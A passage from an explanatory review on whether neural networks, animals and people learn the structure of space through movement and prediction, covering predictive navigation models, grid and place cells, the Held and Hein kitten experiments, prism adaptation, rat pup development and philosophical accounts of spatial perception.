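The Minecraft map also compresses distances. The distance between two codes grew roughly with the logarithm of the distance between the places, so moving two places from 1 to 2 units apart increased the distance between their codes about as much as moving them from 10 to 20 units apart. An affine copy of the room, like the one that Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network learned for sensor positions, would have kept the distances in proportion.

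### Several copies of each view

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022) describes a different kind of model, the clone-structured causal graph, which is designed to keep look-alike places apart by giving every view several hidden states, called clones. In the corridor, red would need two clones, one for the place where a clockwise step leads to green and one for the place where it leads to blue.

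At the start of training, the clones of a view are interchangeable. The model assigns a probability to each move from one clone *z* to the next, given the action *a*. Leaving aside how the agent chooses its actions, the probability of a sequence of views is

Σ P(*z*₁) · P(*z*₂ | *z*₁, *a*₁) · P(*z*₃ | *z*₂, *a*₂) · …,

where the sum runs over every sequence of clones that matches the views. Training alternates between estimating which clones the agent passed through and adjusting the probabilities to fit those estimates. If separating two red rooms makes the observed sequences more probable, the clones come to stand for different rooms.

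In one simulation, the agent explored a room whose interior looked the same almost everywhere. It could face in four directions, and its actions were defined relative to the direction it faced. The model learned four clones for each location, one for each direction, although it received neither locations nor headings. It also learned a single map of a loop-shaped environment after exploring four overlapping parts of it in separate episodes, and could then find the shorter route between parts it had never travelled between.

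The designers supplied a lot of structure. They turned each view into one of a limited set of symbols, fixed which clones belong to each symbol, and gave the model labelled actions instead of muscle signals. The map is only topological, although an agent that takes equal steps can count them to estimate distances.

The evidence that the agent has a map is unusually direct, however, because the agent can use the map to plan routes. The program spreads signals through the graph from the current clone until they reach a clone that matches the goal. Raju and colleagues plot the clones' activity against true positions to show which places the clones represent, but the agent never needs the true positions.

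### Predicting several steps ahead

Daniel Levenstein and colleagues used another test of whether a network has a map. During sleep and rest, place cells often fire in sequences like those that occurred when the animal was moving, which is called replay. If a network has learned how places are connected, its activity might likewise trace possible paths after researchers switch off its sensory input.

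*Sequential predictive learning is a unifying theory for hippocampal representation and replay* describes a simulated agent that moved through a world of coloured tiles and saw the 7-by-7 block in front of it. A recurrent network received this view and the agent's action. The paper reports that every form of predictive learning it tested produced units tuned to places, but many of the networks could not generate replay. Replay appeared only when the network had recurrent connections, received the direction the agent was facing, and predicted several steps ahead.

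In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's interview *Replaying the past, predicting the future* (2025), Levenstein recalls expecting prediction alone to be enough. Instead, the team was stuck for some time with a network that had place cells but no replay, until Levenstein looked again at how the hippocampus works and thought of predicting sequences.

Longer predictions probably help because the network has to keep track of its position without new views to correct it. In the successful networks, activity formed a continuous attractor, a connected set of stable states that matched the layout of the environment. The researchers could steer the replay with an artificial head-direction signal, and the replay included some paths the agent had never taken. *Hippocampal theta sweeps are a data-efficient algorithm for cognitive map formation* (Levenstein, 2025) adds that a network can form the map from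 less sensory data if it predicts by running its own dynamics forward.

*Predictive sequence learning in the hippocampal formation* (2024) seems to disagree, because it reports replay in a model whose recurrent network learns to predict only its next input. The findings may be compatible, since a network can repeat a familiar sequence without a map. Generating new paths that fit the environment is stronger evidence of a map.

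A simpler model helps explain why the prediction horizon, or how far ahead a network predicts, matters. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, placed *S* states in a row. The network received the current state and a displacement of up to *A* places in either direction, and had to predict the resulting state. Each state and each displacement had its own arbitrary label. Many solutions predict perfectly, including ones that memorise every case. Deep networks arranged their codes in the order of the states only when *A* was large enough, and the *A* required grew in proportion to *S*.

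Ratzon and Barak trace this to the best linear rule for the task. For a row whose ends join, their simplest estimate of the number of independent directions the rule effectively uses is

*S*³ / [(2*A* + 1)(*S*² + 2*AS* + *S* − 4*A*² − 4*A* − 1)].

With 100 states, this is about 32 for a horizon of 1, 4 for a horizon of 10, and 1.6 for a horizon of 25. As the horizon grows, one direction becomes much more useful than the others. In the row with two ends, this direction corresponds to adding the displacement to the position. Deep networks tend to learn solutions that use few directions, so they use this one.

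This may be why training on single steps gave an orderly map of the 5-by-5 lattice of cards, where one step covers a large part of the world. In a building with hundreds of distinguishable places, next-step prediction would do much less to make a network learn the layout. This model, too, is given its displacements ready-made.

### What a decoder can and cannot show

Researchers often look for a map by training a probe, or decoder, to estimate the agent's position from the network's code. The four models of first-person exploration differ in how much the evidence for a map depends on such a probe, and in what information about movement the models receive.

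| Model | Information about movement | Evidence of a map |
|---|---|---|
| Recanatesi and colleagues | Ready-made compass steps | Linear fit between activity and true position |
| Gornet and Thomson | None | Decoder network trained on true positions |
| Levenstein | The agent's action and head direction | Replay without sensory input |
| Raju and colleagues | Labels for egocentric actions | The learned graph, and routes planned with it |

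A successful decoder shows that position can be recovered from the code, but not that the network uses it. In the five-room corridor, an agent could store just its last few colours and moves, and a decoder could identify every room from that list even though it isn't a map. A flexible decoder makes this problem worse because it can itself learn much of the conversion from views to positions. In TwoRoom, for example, a flexible probe recovered position almost perfectly from a network that was bad at planning.

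Linear methods are more demanding because they can't undo nonlinear distortions in how the network encodes position. They still require researchers to know the positions, and they don't show that the agent could find its way. Planned routes and replay along new paths come closer to showing this, because the network itself has to produce a sequence of places that fits the environment.

### Networks trained on true positions

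Other researchers trained networks by giving them the correct position. In 2018, two groups trained recurrent networks to do path integration, which means estimating position from one's own movements, and found units that resembled grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many locations, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles. Many neuroscientists think grid cells help animals keep track of their movements.

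As Wang, Morris and colleagues explain in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), Cueva and Wei trained their network to output allocentric coordinates, while Banino and colleagues trained theirs to output the activity of simulated place cells. The designers had already assigned these cells to locations. Cueva and Wei's network also received its direction of travel in an external frame of reference. Banino and colleagues' network received body-centred signals, its forward speed and rate of turning, but its training targets still depended on the true positions. These experiments therefore concern how a network might represent positions when it has to report them, not how an agent could discover positions from sensations.

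Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged even the narrower result in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022) reports that the three tested hundreds of networks. They found that recurrent networks almost always learn path integration but almost never develop grid-like units, unless the designers choose and fine-tune the target output to produce them. They also argued that the resulting units lack important properties of real grid cells, and that the targets may be biologically implausible.

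The target that worked was a difference of Gaussians, which Sorscher and colleagues had used for their simulated place cells. Each cell's activity is a narrow bump minus a wider one, so it peaks at one location and dips in a ring around it. If the wider bump is twice as wide as the narrow one and has the same total, the pattern varies most strongly at a wavelength of about 6.5 times the narrow bump's standard deviation. Three sets of waves with this wavelength, set at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular lattice. The designers' choice of target can therefore favour a grid of a certain size before training begins.

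Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of why such networks form grids and presented it as an explanation of grid cells in the brain as well. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined the theory's assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin.

The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026) partly answers the criticism. It finds that many kinds of model produce the grid structure if they combine an efficient code for position with path integration, so the structure doesn't depend on one special target. But most of these models produce only one module (a group of grid cells with the same spacing), whereas animals have several. Multiple modules appear only when the designers also choose a nonlinear objective.

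Wang and colleagues answer a different part of the question by removing the position targets. Their recurrent network of 2,048 units receives a noisy, partly hidden version of the current sensory observation, along with the agent's speed and change of heading, and predicts the next observation. In one trained network, they counted 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like units. Across ten repetitions, the number of place-like units stayed close to 299, but the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19.

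Grid-like units can therefore emerge without position as the training target, but Schaeffer and colleagues' broader point that they depend on design choices still holds. Wang and colleagues require each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory, as neurons generally are. Without this requirement, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3. When they let the network learn a constant offset for each unit's activity, no units met the usual criterion for being grid-like, though place-like units still emerged. Loosening the criterion's threshold raised the original count from 58 to 542.

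The movement signal mattered less, since grid-like units still appeared when the network received allocentric movement or no movement signal. Presumably, the network could infer its movement from successive observations. These observations were artificial signals that varied smoothly across the arena, not images from a first-person view.

Even a clear grid-like unit is weak evidence of a map. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) found grid-like behaviour in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space. They concluded that grid codes are generally useful. If so, finding a grid code in a network doesn't establish that the network represents places.

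### Exploration and new rooms

A predictive network can only learn about the parts of the world its agent visits. In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) varied how often an agent in a branching maze of 127 locations sought a reward instead of exploring, while keeping the network and its training objective the same. Agents that explored more learned the maze's connections better, and their codes followed its branches more closely. Agents that mostly sought the reward learned poorly organised codes and often failed to identify the rewarded location.

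The same network learned better-organised codes from the recorded paths of mice that explored widely than from those of mice that kept to fewer routes. This result concerns the paths as training data, not the mice's brains. Shilova and colleagues also gave the network its location at each step, so it never had to distinguish places that look alike.

Other recent work gives the network geometric information. In *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), a network predicts both the next image and a relative position, and a path-integration signal constrains the position prediction. This could make the map more coherent, but a map learned this way is weaker evidence that predicting images is enough to learn one.

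Raju and colleagues' model can reuse part of its map in a new room with the same layout. They kept the learned connections between clones and let the model relearn only which view belongs to each clone. After walking around the edge of the new room, the agent could plan a shortcut through the middle, where it had never been. When obstacles blocked the shortcut, it planned another route.

Ratzon and Barak found a simpler form of sharing. They trained one network on two worlds that had the same layout but no labels in common. The network aligned its codes for the two worlds only with a long horizon. Because it learned both worlds together, this doesn't show that knowing one would help it learn the other.

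In one simulation, Wang and colleagues trained their network in two rooms separated by a wall, then removed the wall. The grid-like patterns merged into a single lattice across both rooms, while the place-like units kept their locations. The network trained for 60,000 steps in each room and another 80,000 after the wall was removed, although they describe such results in their summary as obtained "without retraining". The experiment therefore shows how a map changes with further learning, but it doesn't show that the map works immediately in the new layout.

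None of these models both learns from raw motor signals and first-person images and can immediately use its map in a room with a different layout. Raju and colleagues come closest to immediate reuse, but their agent is given labelled actions, and the new room is in effect one it has already seen in other colours. Gornet and Thomson use realistic images and no movement labels, but the largest change they report is moving the trees within the same world. After that change, the areas where their network's units were active overlapped with the earlier areas by about 83%.

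## Do animals and people learn space by moving?

By moving, animals and people learn how to act on what they see, but there is much less evidence that they learn the structure of space this way. Before rat pups open their eyes, groups of their brain cells are already active in patterns suited to a map of space.

This question involves three claims. The weakest is that movement helps an animal learn about space, perhaps only by making it pay attention. A stronger claim is that the animal must produce the movement itself, so being carried past the same views would not be enough. The third is that the animal learns the structure of space, including how many dimensions there are and which places are neighbours. This doesn't follow from the other two, because a kitten might need to walk before it can guide its paws by sight even if it was born with a sense of space.

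### The kittens in the carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the claim about self-movement in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963). They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which had lived in darkness until the experiment. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit cylinder with a striped wall. One kitten wore a harness and could walk around a central post. Its movements drove a small gondola on the other side of the post, which carried the second kitten with its feet off the floor. Both kittens therefore saw much the same visual changes, but only the first caused them by walking.

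Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards a surface to see whether it would put out its paws. They also placed the kitten on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one side and far below the other. The active kittens put out their paws and stepped down on the shallow side. The passive kittens didn't put out their paws and chose the deep side about as often as the shallow one. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed both tests.

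The passive kitten's view changed, but the changes didn't depend on its leg movements. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's network was in a similar situation when the scene moved during every jump.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes further experiments that Hein and colleagues ran in 1970. In one, each kitten saw with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode passively. It later passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so passive riding had not simply made it afraid to move. In another, kittens that had first ridden passively took longer to learn to put out their paws than kittens that had always walked. Passive riding may therefore have done some harm, perhaps because the kittens learned that their steps had no effect on what they saw.

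### What the passive kittens lacked

The passive kittens' failure on the cliff doesn't show that they couldn't see depth. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) reports the objection that the active and passive kittens may have had the same visual experience, and that the passive ones had not yet learned which leg movements went with it.

Other results support this reading. Kittens that grow up without seeing their paws still put them out when they approach a surface, but can't aim them accurately. Kittens that have seen their limbs with only one eye can aim them only when using that eye. These skills seem to be learned separately, whereas a general lack of depth perception should have impaired them together. In a later progress report, Hein adds that kittens can't learn to reach by sight until they can walk by sight, and suggests that eye movements might provide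 an innate link on which the other skills build.

Attention is another possible explanation. Richard Walk and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new groups of kittens that couldn't walk. One group sat still and watched toy cars race round a track. Kittens in the other group could each drive a cart by lifting their head to close a switch. Both groups later distinguished the two sides of the cliff, whereas kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. So walking isn't necessary to pass the test. But as Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out, all these kittens could move their heads and eyes, and could have learned how those movements changed their view. No version of the carousel has tested a kitten that couldn't move at all.

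The experiment with one eye at a time doesn't rule out the attention explanation either. If kittens pay less attention while being carried, the eye they use on those rides gets less practice at attentive looking.

### Mice that ran without moving the scene

Bo Wang (2017), in *The role of visuomotor coupling in the development of sensory processing*, used virtual reality for a similar experiment. Mice raised in darkness had six two-hour sessions on a spherical treadmill, with their heads fixed, facing a virtual corridor. For half of the mice, running moved the corridor past them. Each of the others was paired with one of these mice and saw the corridor move with its partner's running, regardless of its own.

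The experiment tested how the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, responds when a prediction fails. While the mouse ran, the corridor sometimes froze for one second. In mice whose running had controlled the scene, 865 of 2,259 excitatory neurons (38%) responded to these halts. As a group, these neurons did not respond when the mouse stood still and watched a recording of the same halts, so the response depended on running as well as on the image. In mice whose running had not controlled the scene, 20% of neurons responded to the halts, and they responded about as strongly to the recording, which suggests they were reacting mainly to the image.

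So mice need to experience how running changes the view before these neurons can compare the two properly. The comparison recovered quickly, and after eight days that included normal living conditions, the two groups responded alike.

On the visual cliff, however, both groups failed, while normally reared mice always chose the safe side. Bo Wang warns that the test is hard to interpret because the mice were reluctant to step down at all. Still, the result does not support the idea that controlling the scene is enough for normal behaviour on the cliff. Both groups later learned to navigate a two-dimensional virtual world within six hours of training.

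People show a similar response to failed predictions. *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* measured electrical activity over the back of the head while people moved around with a display that sometimes froze. The freezes produced much larger responses than a replay of the same images, but participants sat during the replay, so the two conditions also differed in posture.

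### Telling one's own movements from the world's

Such comparisons have a long history. In 1950, Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstädt gave the name *reafference* to sensory changes that an animal causes by moving, and *exafference* to those caused by anything else. They proposed that when the brain commands a movement, it keeps a copy of the command, called an efference copy, and uses it to separate the two. For an eye movement, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule as

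exafference = efference copy + shift of the image.

If the eye turns 10 degrees to the right, the efference copy is +10 and the image shifts by −10. The sum is zero, so the world appears still. The same rule explains the jumping scene that Helmholtz cited. When someone with paralysed eyes tries to turn them 10 degrees to the right, the efference copy is still +10 but the image doesn't shift, so the sum is +10.

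This gives an animal a way to make the distinction that Poincaré's argument requires. But the brain doesn't seem to do the subtraction very accurately. People can fail to notice that a scene has shifted during an eye movement, even when the shift is 30% of the size of the movement, or 3 degrees for a 10-degree movement. An alternative theory is that the visual system remembers a few objects near where the eye is about to land and looks for them afterwards. If it finds them where it expects them, the world appears stable.

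Held extended the idea in 1961, proposing that the brain stores motor commands together with the sensory changes that followed them, and updates this store with experience. This is close to what machine-learning researchers call a forward model. Held's proposal implies that if something changes the usual sensory consequences of movement, people should need to move to learn the new ones.

### Prisms and inverting lenses

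Helmholtz had already studied such a change in the nineteenth century by reaching for targets while wearing prisms that shifted everything he saw 16 to 18 degrees to the left. At first his hand went too far left, but it became accurate with practice. When he took the prisms off, it went too far right. This error in the opposite direction, called an after-effect, is now the standard measure of adaptation.

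George Stratton made a more drastic change in the 1890s by wearing lenses that turned the image in one eye upside down and covering the other eye. He wore them for 21.5 hours over three days, and later for 81.5 hours over eight days. At first, simple actions took effort, and the scene seemed to swing when he moved his head. By the end, he could do many things fluently, and the world often looked the right way up.

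Held's experiments compared active with passive practice. In one, people looked at their own hand through a prism while they moved it, while an experimenter moved it for them, or while it stayed still. Only those who moved their own hand learned to compensate. In another experiment, people who walked around wearing prisms adapted, while people whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who propelled the wheelchair themselves didn't adapt either. Bermejo and colleagues report that Held's team concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour being adapted. The wheelchair result doesn't fit easily with the simple claim that self-movement is what matters, because the people who propelled themselves produced all their own movements. Bermejo and colleagues suggest that these people would have adapted eventually, since an unfamiliar way of moving takes longer to learn.

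Several later studies found no significant difference between active and passive practice. In two other studies, people adapted without moving at all. So self-movement isn't necessary for adapting to prisms.

The rival explanation is that people adapt because they see their hand in one place and feel it in another. If the prism shifts the view 17 degrees to the left, the hand looks 17 degrees further left than it feels, whether the person moves it, someone else moves it, or it stays still. The conflict is easier to notice during active movement because people feel the position of a limb more accurately when they move it themselves. This explanation therefore predicts that people can adapt without active practice, but that active practice often works better.

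The two accounts also differ on what changes. In Held's account, people learn new links between commands and sensations, while in the conflict account, the felt position of the arm usually shifts to match what they see. Stratton's diary supports the conflict account. When he took off the inverting lenses after eight days, the old arrangement looked surprising, but he hardly felt that things were upside down. If the visual field itself had turned over, normal vision should have looked inverted. But Helmholtz's practice with one hand also improved the other, so a change in the felt position of one arm can't be the whole explanation.

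Whichever account is right, these experiments provide little evidence about whether people learn the structure of space, because an adult who adapts is realigning two senses that are both already spatial. A prism shifts all visible positions by roughly the same angle, and Stratton's lenses rotated them all by 180 degrees. Both changes preserve which places are neighbours, how many dimensions there are, and which steps are equal. In the notation **h** = A**p** + **b** from the work on motor states, the prism mainly changes **b**, and the lenses reverse the sign of A. Laflaquière and colleagues' agents can't determine **b** or the sign of A by comparing sensations.

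### Two people holding one sensor

To test whether control itself matters, an experimenter has to give two people the same movements and sensations but let only one of them decide how to move. Most experiments don't do this. When researchers disconnect sensations from a passive person's movements, they remove the person's control but also destroy the regular relation between movement and sensation, so either loss could explain a poor result.

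Froese and Ortiz-Garin avoided this problem with a sensory substitution device, which uses one sense to convey information that usually comes through another. Theirs measures the distance to nearby objects and converts it into vibration in the hand. They fixed two devices to one sliding bar and sat two blindfolded people on opposite sides. One person slid the bar beneath two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, while the other rested a hand on the second device and let the hand move with it. Both then had to say which object was wider.

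Froese and Ortiz-Garin tested 35 pairs, with 60 trials per pair, and found no evidence that the active person did better. An earlier study with a similar design, in which people identified solid shapes through a moving stylus, found a small but not statistically significant advantage for active people. Neither result proves that control makes no difference. Some of Froese and Ortiz-Garin's participants said they solved the task by strategies that didn't involve perceiving objects in space, and both people in each pair had decades of experience moving their arms.

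Controlling their own movement can still affect what people see at a given moment. Bermejo and colleagues describe experiments by Mark Wexler that used moving images whose depth could be interpreted in more than one way. People interpreted the same images differently when they moved their own heads than when someone else moved them. The movement command therefore contributes to adult vision, even if people can learn some things without one.

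### A belt that points north

Sensory augmentation, unlike substitution, gives people information that none of their senses normally provides. The best-known example is a belt of small vibrating motors linked to a compass. The motor closest to north vibrates. This gives the wearer a simple new sensorimotor contingency, in which turning a quarter circle to the right moves the vibration a quarter of the way round the waist to the left.

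In *Beyond sensory substitution* (2005), Nagel and colleagues had four people wear such a belt for six weeks. The wearers learned to use its signal in navigation tasks, and two reported a qualitative change in their experience. In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016), König, Schumann and colleagues followed nine wearers for seven weeks and compared them with five other people. Wearers reported changes in how they perceived space and more confidence in finding their way. Recordings also showed changes in their sleep early in the training, and in activity in brain areas involved in movement and navigation.

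The groups were small, and the wearers knew what the belt was for, so their expectations could explain some of what they reported. The brain recordings are harder to explain that way, but they show that the training had an effect, not that the wearers gained a new kind of spatial perception. Testing the belt also can't show how anyone first learns space, because its wearers could already walk around a city. The belt gave them a more reliable sense of direction within a space they knew.

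### What infants learn from their own movements

Infants have much less experience. In the mobile paradigm, an experimenter connects one of an infant's limbs to a mobile above the cot, so that the mobile moves whenever the limb does. Infants come to move more when they are connected, and many researchers have taken this as a sign that infants detect the contingency between their own movement and the mobile's.

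The increase in infants' movement may be a weaker sign than it seems. In computer simulations reviewed in *Making the World Behave*, an agent shows the same increase by repeating whatever was followed by a reward, without representing cause and effect. The effect also seems less robust in laboratories than in infants' homes, according to Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) in *6-Month-Old Infants' Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*. They tried to make it easier to detect by stimulating infants' wrists instead of moving a mobile. *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants* applies a stricter test at 4, 6 and 8 months, which is whether infants increase the movements of the connected arm only, since an excited infant would probably move both.

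Studies of anticipation, in which infants look towards an effect before it happens, provide better evidence. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* (Jacquey et al., 2019) reviews several. By 6 to 8 months, infants who can make a picture appear by moving their eyes anticipate its appearance. At 10 months, they anticipate a video that starts when they press a button. The ability to go from an effect back to the movement that produces it develops later. After learning that two eye movements produced different sounds, 12-month-olds could make the movement that matched each sound, but 7-month-olds could not.

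So infants can learn to predict the effects of their actions within their first year. But a link between a button and a video has no geometry, so an infant could learn many such links without discovering that movements combine, cancel one another, or lead to the same place by different routes. These experiments don't test whether infants learn these facts about movement.

Research on crawling addresses the question more directly. *Effects of Matched and Mismatched Visual Flow and Gait Speeds* (2025) cites work in which infants with at least three weeks of crawling experience had electrical brain responses to visual flow like those of older children and adults, unlike infants who had not crawled. Crawling may have caused this, although infants who crawl earlier may differ in other ways. In Karen Adolph's studies, infants who had learned to avoid dangerous drops while crawling didn't automatically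 avoid them when they started to walk. As with the kittens' paws, infants seem to learn what a view means for one particular action.

### Animals that avoid a drop without practice

Some animals need little or no such practice. Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)* reports that no chicks, lambs or kids crossed to the deep side of the visual cliff. When the experimenters put them there, they froze, even after repeated harmless trials. These species can walk soon after birth, but kittens develop more slowly. Kittens that lived in darkness for their first 27 days showed no preference between the shallow and deep sides at first, but caught up with other kittens after about a week of light. The human infants in the original experiments were old enough to crawl, so their caution doesn't show what they could see at birth.

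In 1842, Samuel Bailey cited young animals of this kind as evidence against Berkeley. If an animal can see where things are as soon as it opens its eyes, it can't have learned distance by associating sight with touch. Defenders of Berkeley replied that such animals might be born with the association. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defenders who say this give up the claim that individuals learn to see distance, but keep the claim that sight conveys distance only through its links to movement and touch.

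Sensorimotor theorists can give the same reply. Natural selection could favour nervous systems that fit the regular effects of movement, so a lamb could inherit what a network has to learn. The lamb's behaviour is therefore evidence against the claim that every individual must discover space for itself, but not against the claim that perceiving space depends on sensorimotor contingencies. However, if this reply makes the theory compatible with spatial behaviour appearing either early or late, then neither can count as evidence for the theory.

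### Maps in the brains of rat pups

Recordings from rats can show more directly when spatial structure appears. In 2010, two groups recorded from the brains of rat pups as they first explored outside the nest, at about 16 days old. Rosamund Langston led one group in Trondheim, and the other reported its results in Wills, Cacucci and colleagues (2010), *Development of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map in Preweanling Rats*. Both found that head-direction cells, each of which fires when the head faces a particular way, were already much like those of adults. They also found place cells, which became more precise and stable over the following weeks. But the groups disagreed about grid cells. According to Scientific American's *Lost?*, Langston's group recorded early ones at day 16, while Wills and colleagues found stable ones only later.

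Muessig, Hauser and colleagues (2016), in *Place Cell Networks in Pre-weanling Rats Show Associative Memory Properties*, found that from 16 days of age, rats' place cells already formed a new pattern of activity in an unfamiliar place and could restore a familiar pattern when some of the usual cues were missing. Until about three weeks of age, however, place cells encoded position best near walls. *A Developmental Switch in Place Cell Accuracy Coincides with Grid Cell Maturation* reports that they became equally accurate everywhere at about the time that stable grid cells appeared.

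By the time pups leave the nest, they have been able to see for several days, so these results left open whether they need experience of space to develop the cells. *Coherence among Head Direction Cells before Eye Opening in Rat Pups* (Bjerknes, Langston and colleagues, 2014) studied younger pups, whose eyes were still closed. The cells' preferred directions drifted together, so the angles between them stayed the same. The cells were already organised relative to one another, although their directions were not yet fixed to the room.

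*Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development* (Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues, 2026) found the same for position. The researchers looked at the pattern of activity across many cells at once. The possible patterns form a ring for head-direction cells and a torus for grid cells with the same spacing, whose firing repeats in two directions. The researchers could look for these shapes without the animal going anywhere. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, they recorded up to about 1,000 units at a time from sleeping pups.

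Rings appeared by day 9 and tori by day 10. The tori started to line up with landmarks when the pups began to explore, and single cells had stable, regularly spaced firing fields by three weeks. This may help explain why the 2010 studies found grid cells so late in development. Those studies looked for single cells that fired at fixed places in a box, which a cell can't do until its network is anchored to the box.

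The table compares these dates with the development of the senses and movement, as described in *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014).

| Age in days | Senses and movement | Spatial cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Weak neural responses to rotation; pups start to pivot on the spot | None reported |
| 7–9 | Pivoting peaks and crawling begins; responses to rotation become largely adult-like | Traces of directional tuning, then rings |
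| 10 | Pups begin to travel short distances in an open arena | Tori |
| 11–15 | Ears open, then eyes; walking on four legs begins | Head-direction cells that drift together |
| 15–18 | First trips out of the nest | Adult-like direction cells, early place cells, tori begin to align with landmarks |
| 20–23 | Running, climbing and jumping | Stable grid cells |

A torus has two dimensions and a definite arrangement of neighbours, so the pups had a topological structure suited to a flat surface before they could have learned one from sight or exploration. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that each animal learns the structure of space from experience. Guardamagna and colleagues conclude that spatial representations are preconfigured and that experience later anchors them to the world. The timing supports this conclusion, because the tori appeared abruptly, at the same time as a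 change in the balance of activity that occurs across much of the cortex at that age.

But the pups had already been pivoting for about six days when the rings appeared, and their sense of rotation was working. They had also been crawling and pushing through a pile of littermates for a few days before the tori appeared. Wills and colleagues had warned in 2014 that such activity in the nest might give pups important experience of movement and orientation. To rule out a role for this experience, researchers would have to prevent pups from moving, or block their sense of rotation, and see whether the rings and tori still appeared on time.

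A torus also can't represent a pup's location until its states correspond to places, and the pup seems to need experience to create that correspondence. This is similar to the many networks whose designers supplied a suitable structure and used training to connect it to sensations, but the pup's structure probably comes from inherited development.

Prediction may partly explain how cells tuned to direction and place develop in pups. Marco Abrate, Caswell Barry and Thomas Wills trained a recurrent network on simulated paths that matched how pups move at three stages, which they call crawl, walk and run. LIDo's *From movement to cognitive maps* explains that the network received a panoramic view, its speed and its rate of turning, and learned to predict the next view. Units tuned to direction appeared before units tuned to place, as in real pups. Making the views change faster without changing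 the style of movement did not have the same effect. The model also predicted that more cells would respond to a combination of place and direction as pups grew up, and the researchers confirmed this in recordings from the hippocampus.

This 2026 work suggests that how pups move could influence when their direction and place cells mature. It doesn't explain where the grid comes from, because the researchers supplied the grid-cell signals at the last stage. The tracking data also came from pups at least 11 days old, and the rings and tori had already appeared by that age.

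## Does mastering contingencies amount to perceiving space?

Good prediction is not enough for perceiving space. Garcia Ortiz and Laflaquière's lattice network predicted its sensations perfectly but had no spatial map. Other networks do encode positions, but that doesn't settle whether anything appears to them as being to the left and within reach. Philosophers disagree about what perceiving space this way would require, and some doubt that movement plays much of a role.

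### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

In 1966 the psychologist Irvin Rock objected to Held's proposal that the brain stores motor commands together with their sensory effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is that such a store lets people anticipate what they would see if they moved a hand in a certain way, but doesn't let them work out how to move the hand to a cup. It clearly explains only why they are surprised when the view changes in an unusual way.

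The philosopher Rick Grush later turned this into a distinction between knowing what an action will lead to and knowing which action will achieve a goal. For example, someone may recognise that a series of chess moves will force a grandmaster into checkmate without being nearly good enough to think of those moves. Sensorimotor contingency theories mostly rely on knowledge of what actions lead to, but Grush argued in 2007 that perceiving space depends on knowing what to do.

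Grush built on Gareth Evans, who asked in 1982 what it is to hear a sound as coming from the left. Evans thought that signals that vary with a sound's position have spatial meaning for a creature only if they belong to a complex network of connections between what it perceives and what it is disposed to do, such as turn left. On this view, sight, hearing and touch share one egocentric space because they all guide the same behaviour.

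One difficulty is that seeing a cup on the left doesn't lead to any particular behaviour, since people may grasp it, push it away or ignore it. Grush replies that spatial content depends on the details that any action on the cup would require, such as the direction the hand would have to move, and not on what the person does.

Grush also describes how a brain might work out those details. Suppose a light appears 10 degrees to the right of the line of sight while the eyes point straight ahead. The light is then 10 degrees to the right of the nose. It is in the same direction if the eyes have turned 30 degrees to the right and the light appears 20 degrees to the left of the line of sight. The sensations and the eye positions differ, but both cases call for the same turn of the head. In Grush's proposal, the cortex combines the sensory state **s** and the posture **m** into a list of numbers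 **b**, which groups such cases together. Each type of action has its own table of weights W, and the details of the movement **u** are

**u** = W**b**(**s**, **m**).

Reaching and looking use different tables but the same **b**.

Laflaquière and colleagues' simulated arms group the postures that always give the same sensation, which locates the agent's sensor. Grush instead groups combinations of sensation and posture that call for the same movement, which locates the object. An agent could know exactly where its camera was and still be unable to point at a lamp in the camera's image.

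A defender of prediction can answer that an agent that knows what its movements will do can work out which movement to make by searching. Ivashkov and colleagues' program reaches a goal this way. Evans would probably not accept this as perceiving where the goal is, because he says that spatial information is expressed directly in behaviour "issuing from no calculation". The agents that cancel changes by moving come closer to what he had in mind, because they have to find the right movement. Poincaré's account of space relies on this kind of cancelling, so it already included knowledge of what to do.

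Noë rejects the demand. In *Précis of Action in Perception* (Noë, 2006), he says that seeing depends on understanding how movement affects sensation, but that it need not be *for* guiding action. He discusses people with optic ataxia, who have damage to the parietal cortex and reach for objects in the wrong place, yet have little difficulty reporting where those objects are. This is awkward for Evans and Grush, at least if they think perceiving a location requires being ready to reach for it. They could answer that the patients can still look at the object or describe where it is, but they would then need to say which actions matter.

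### Where the spatial meaning of movement comes from

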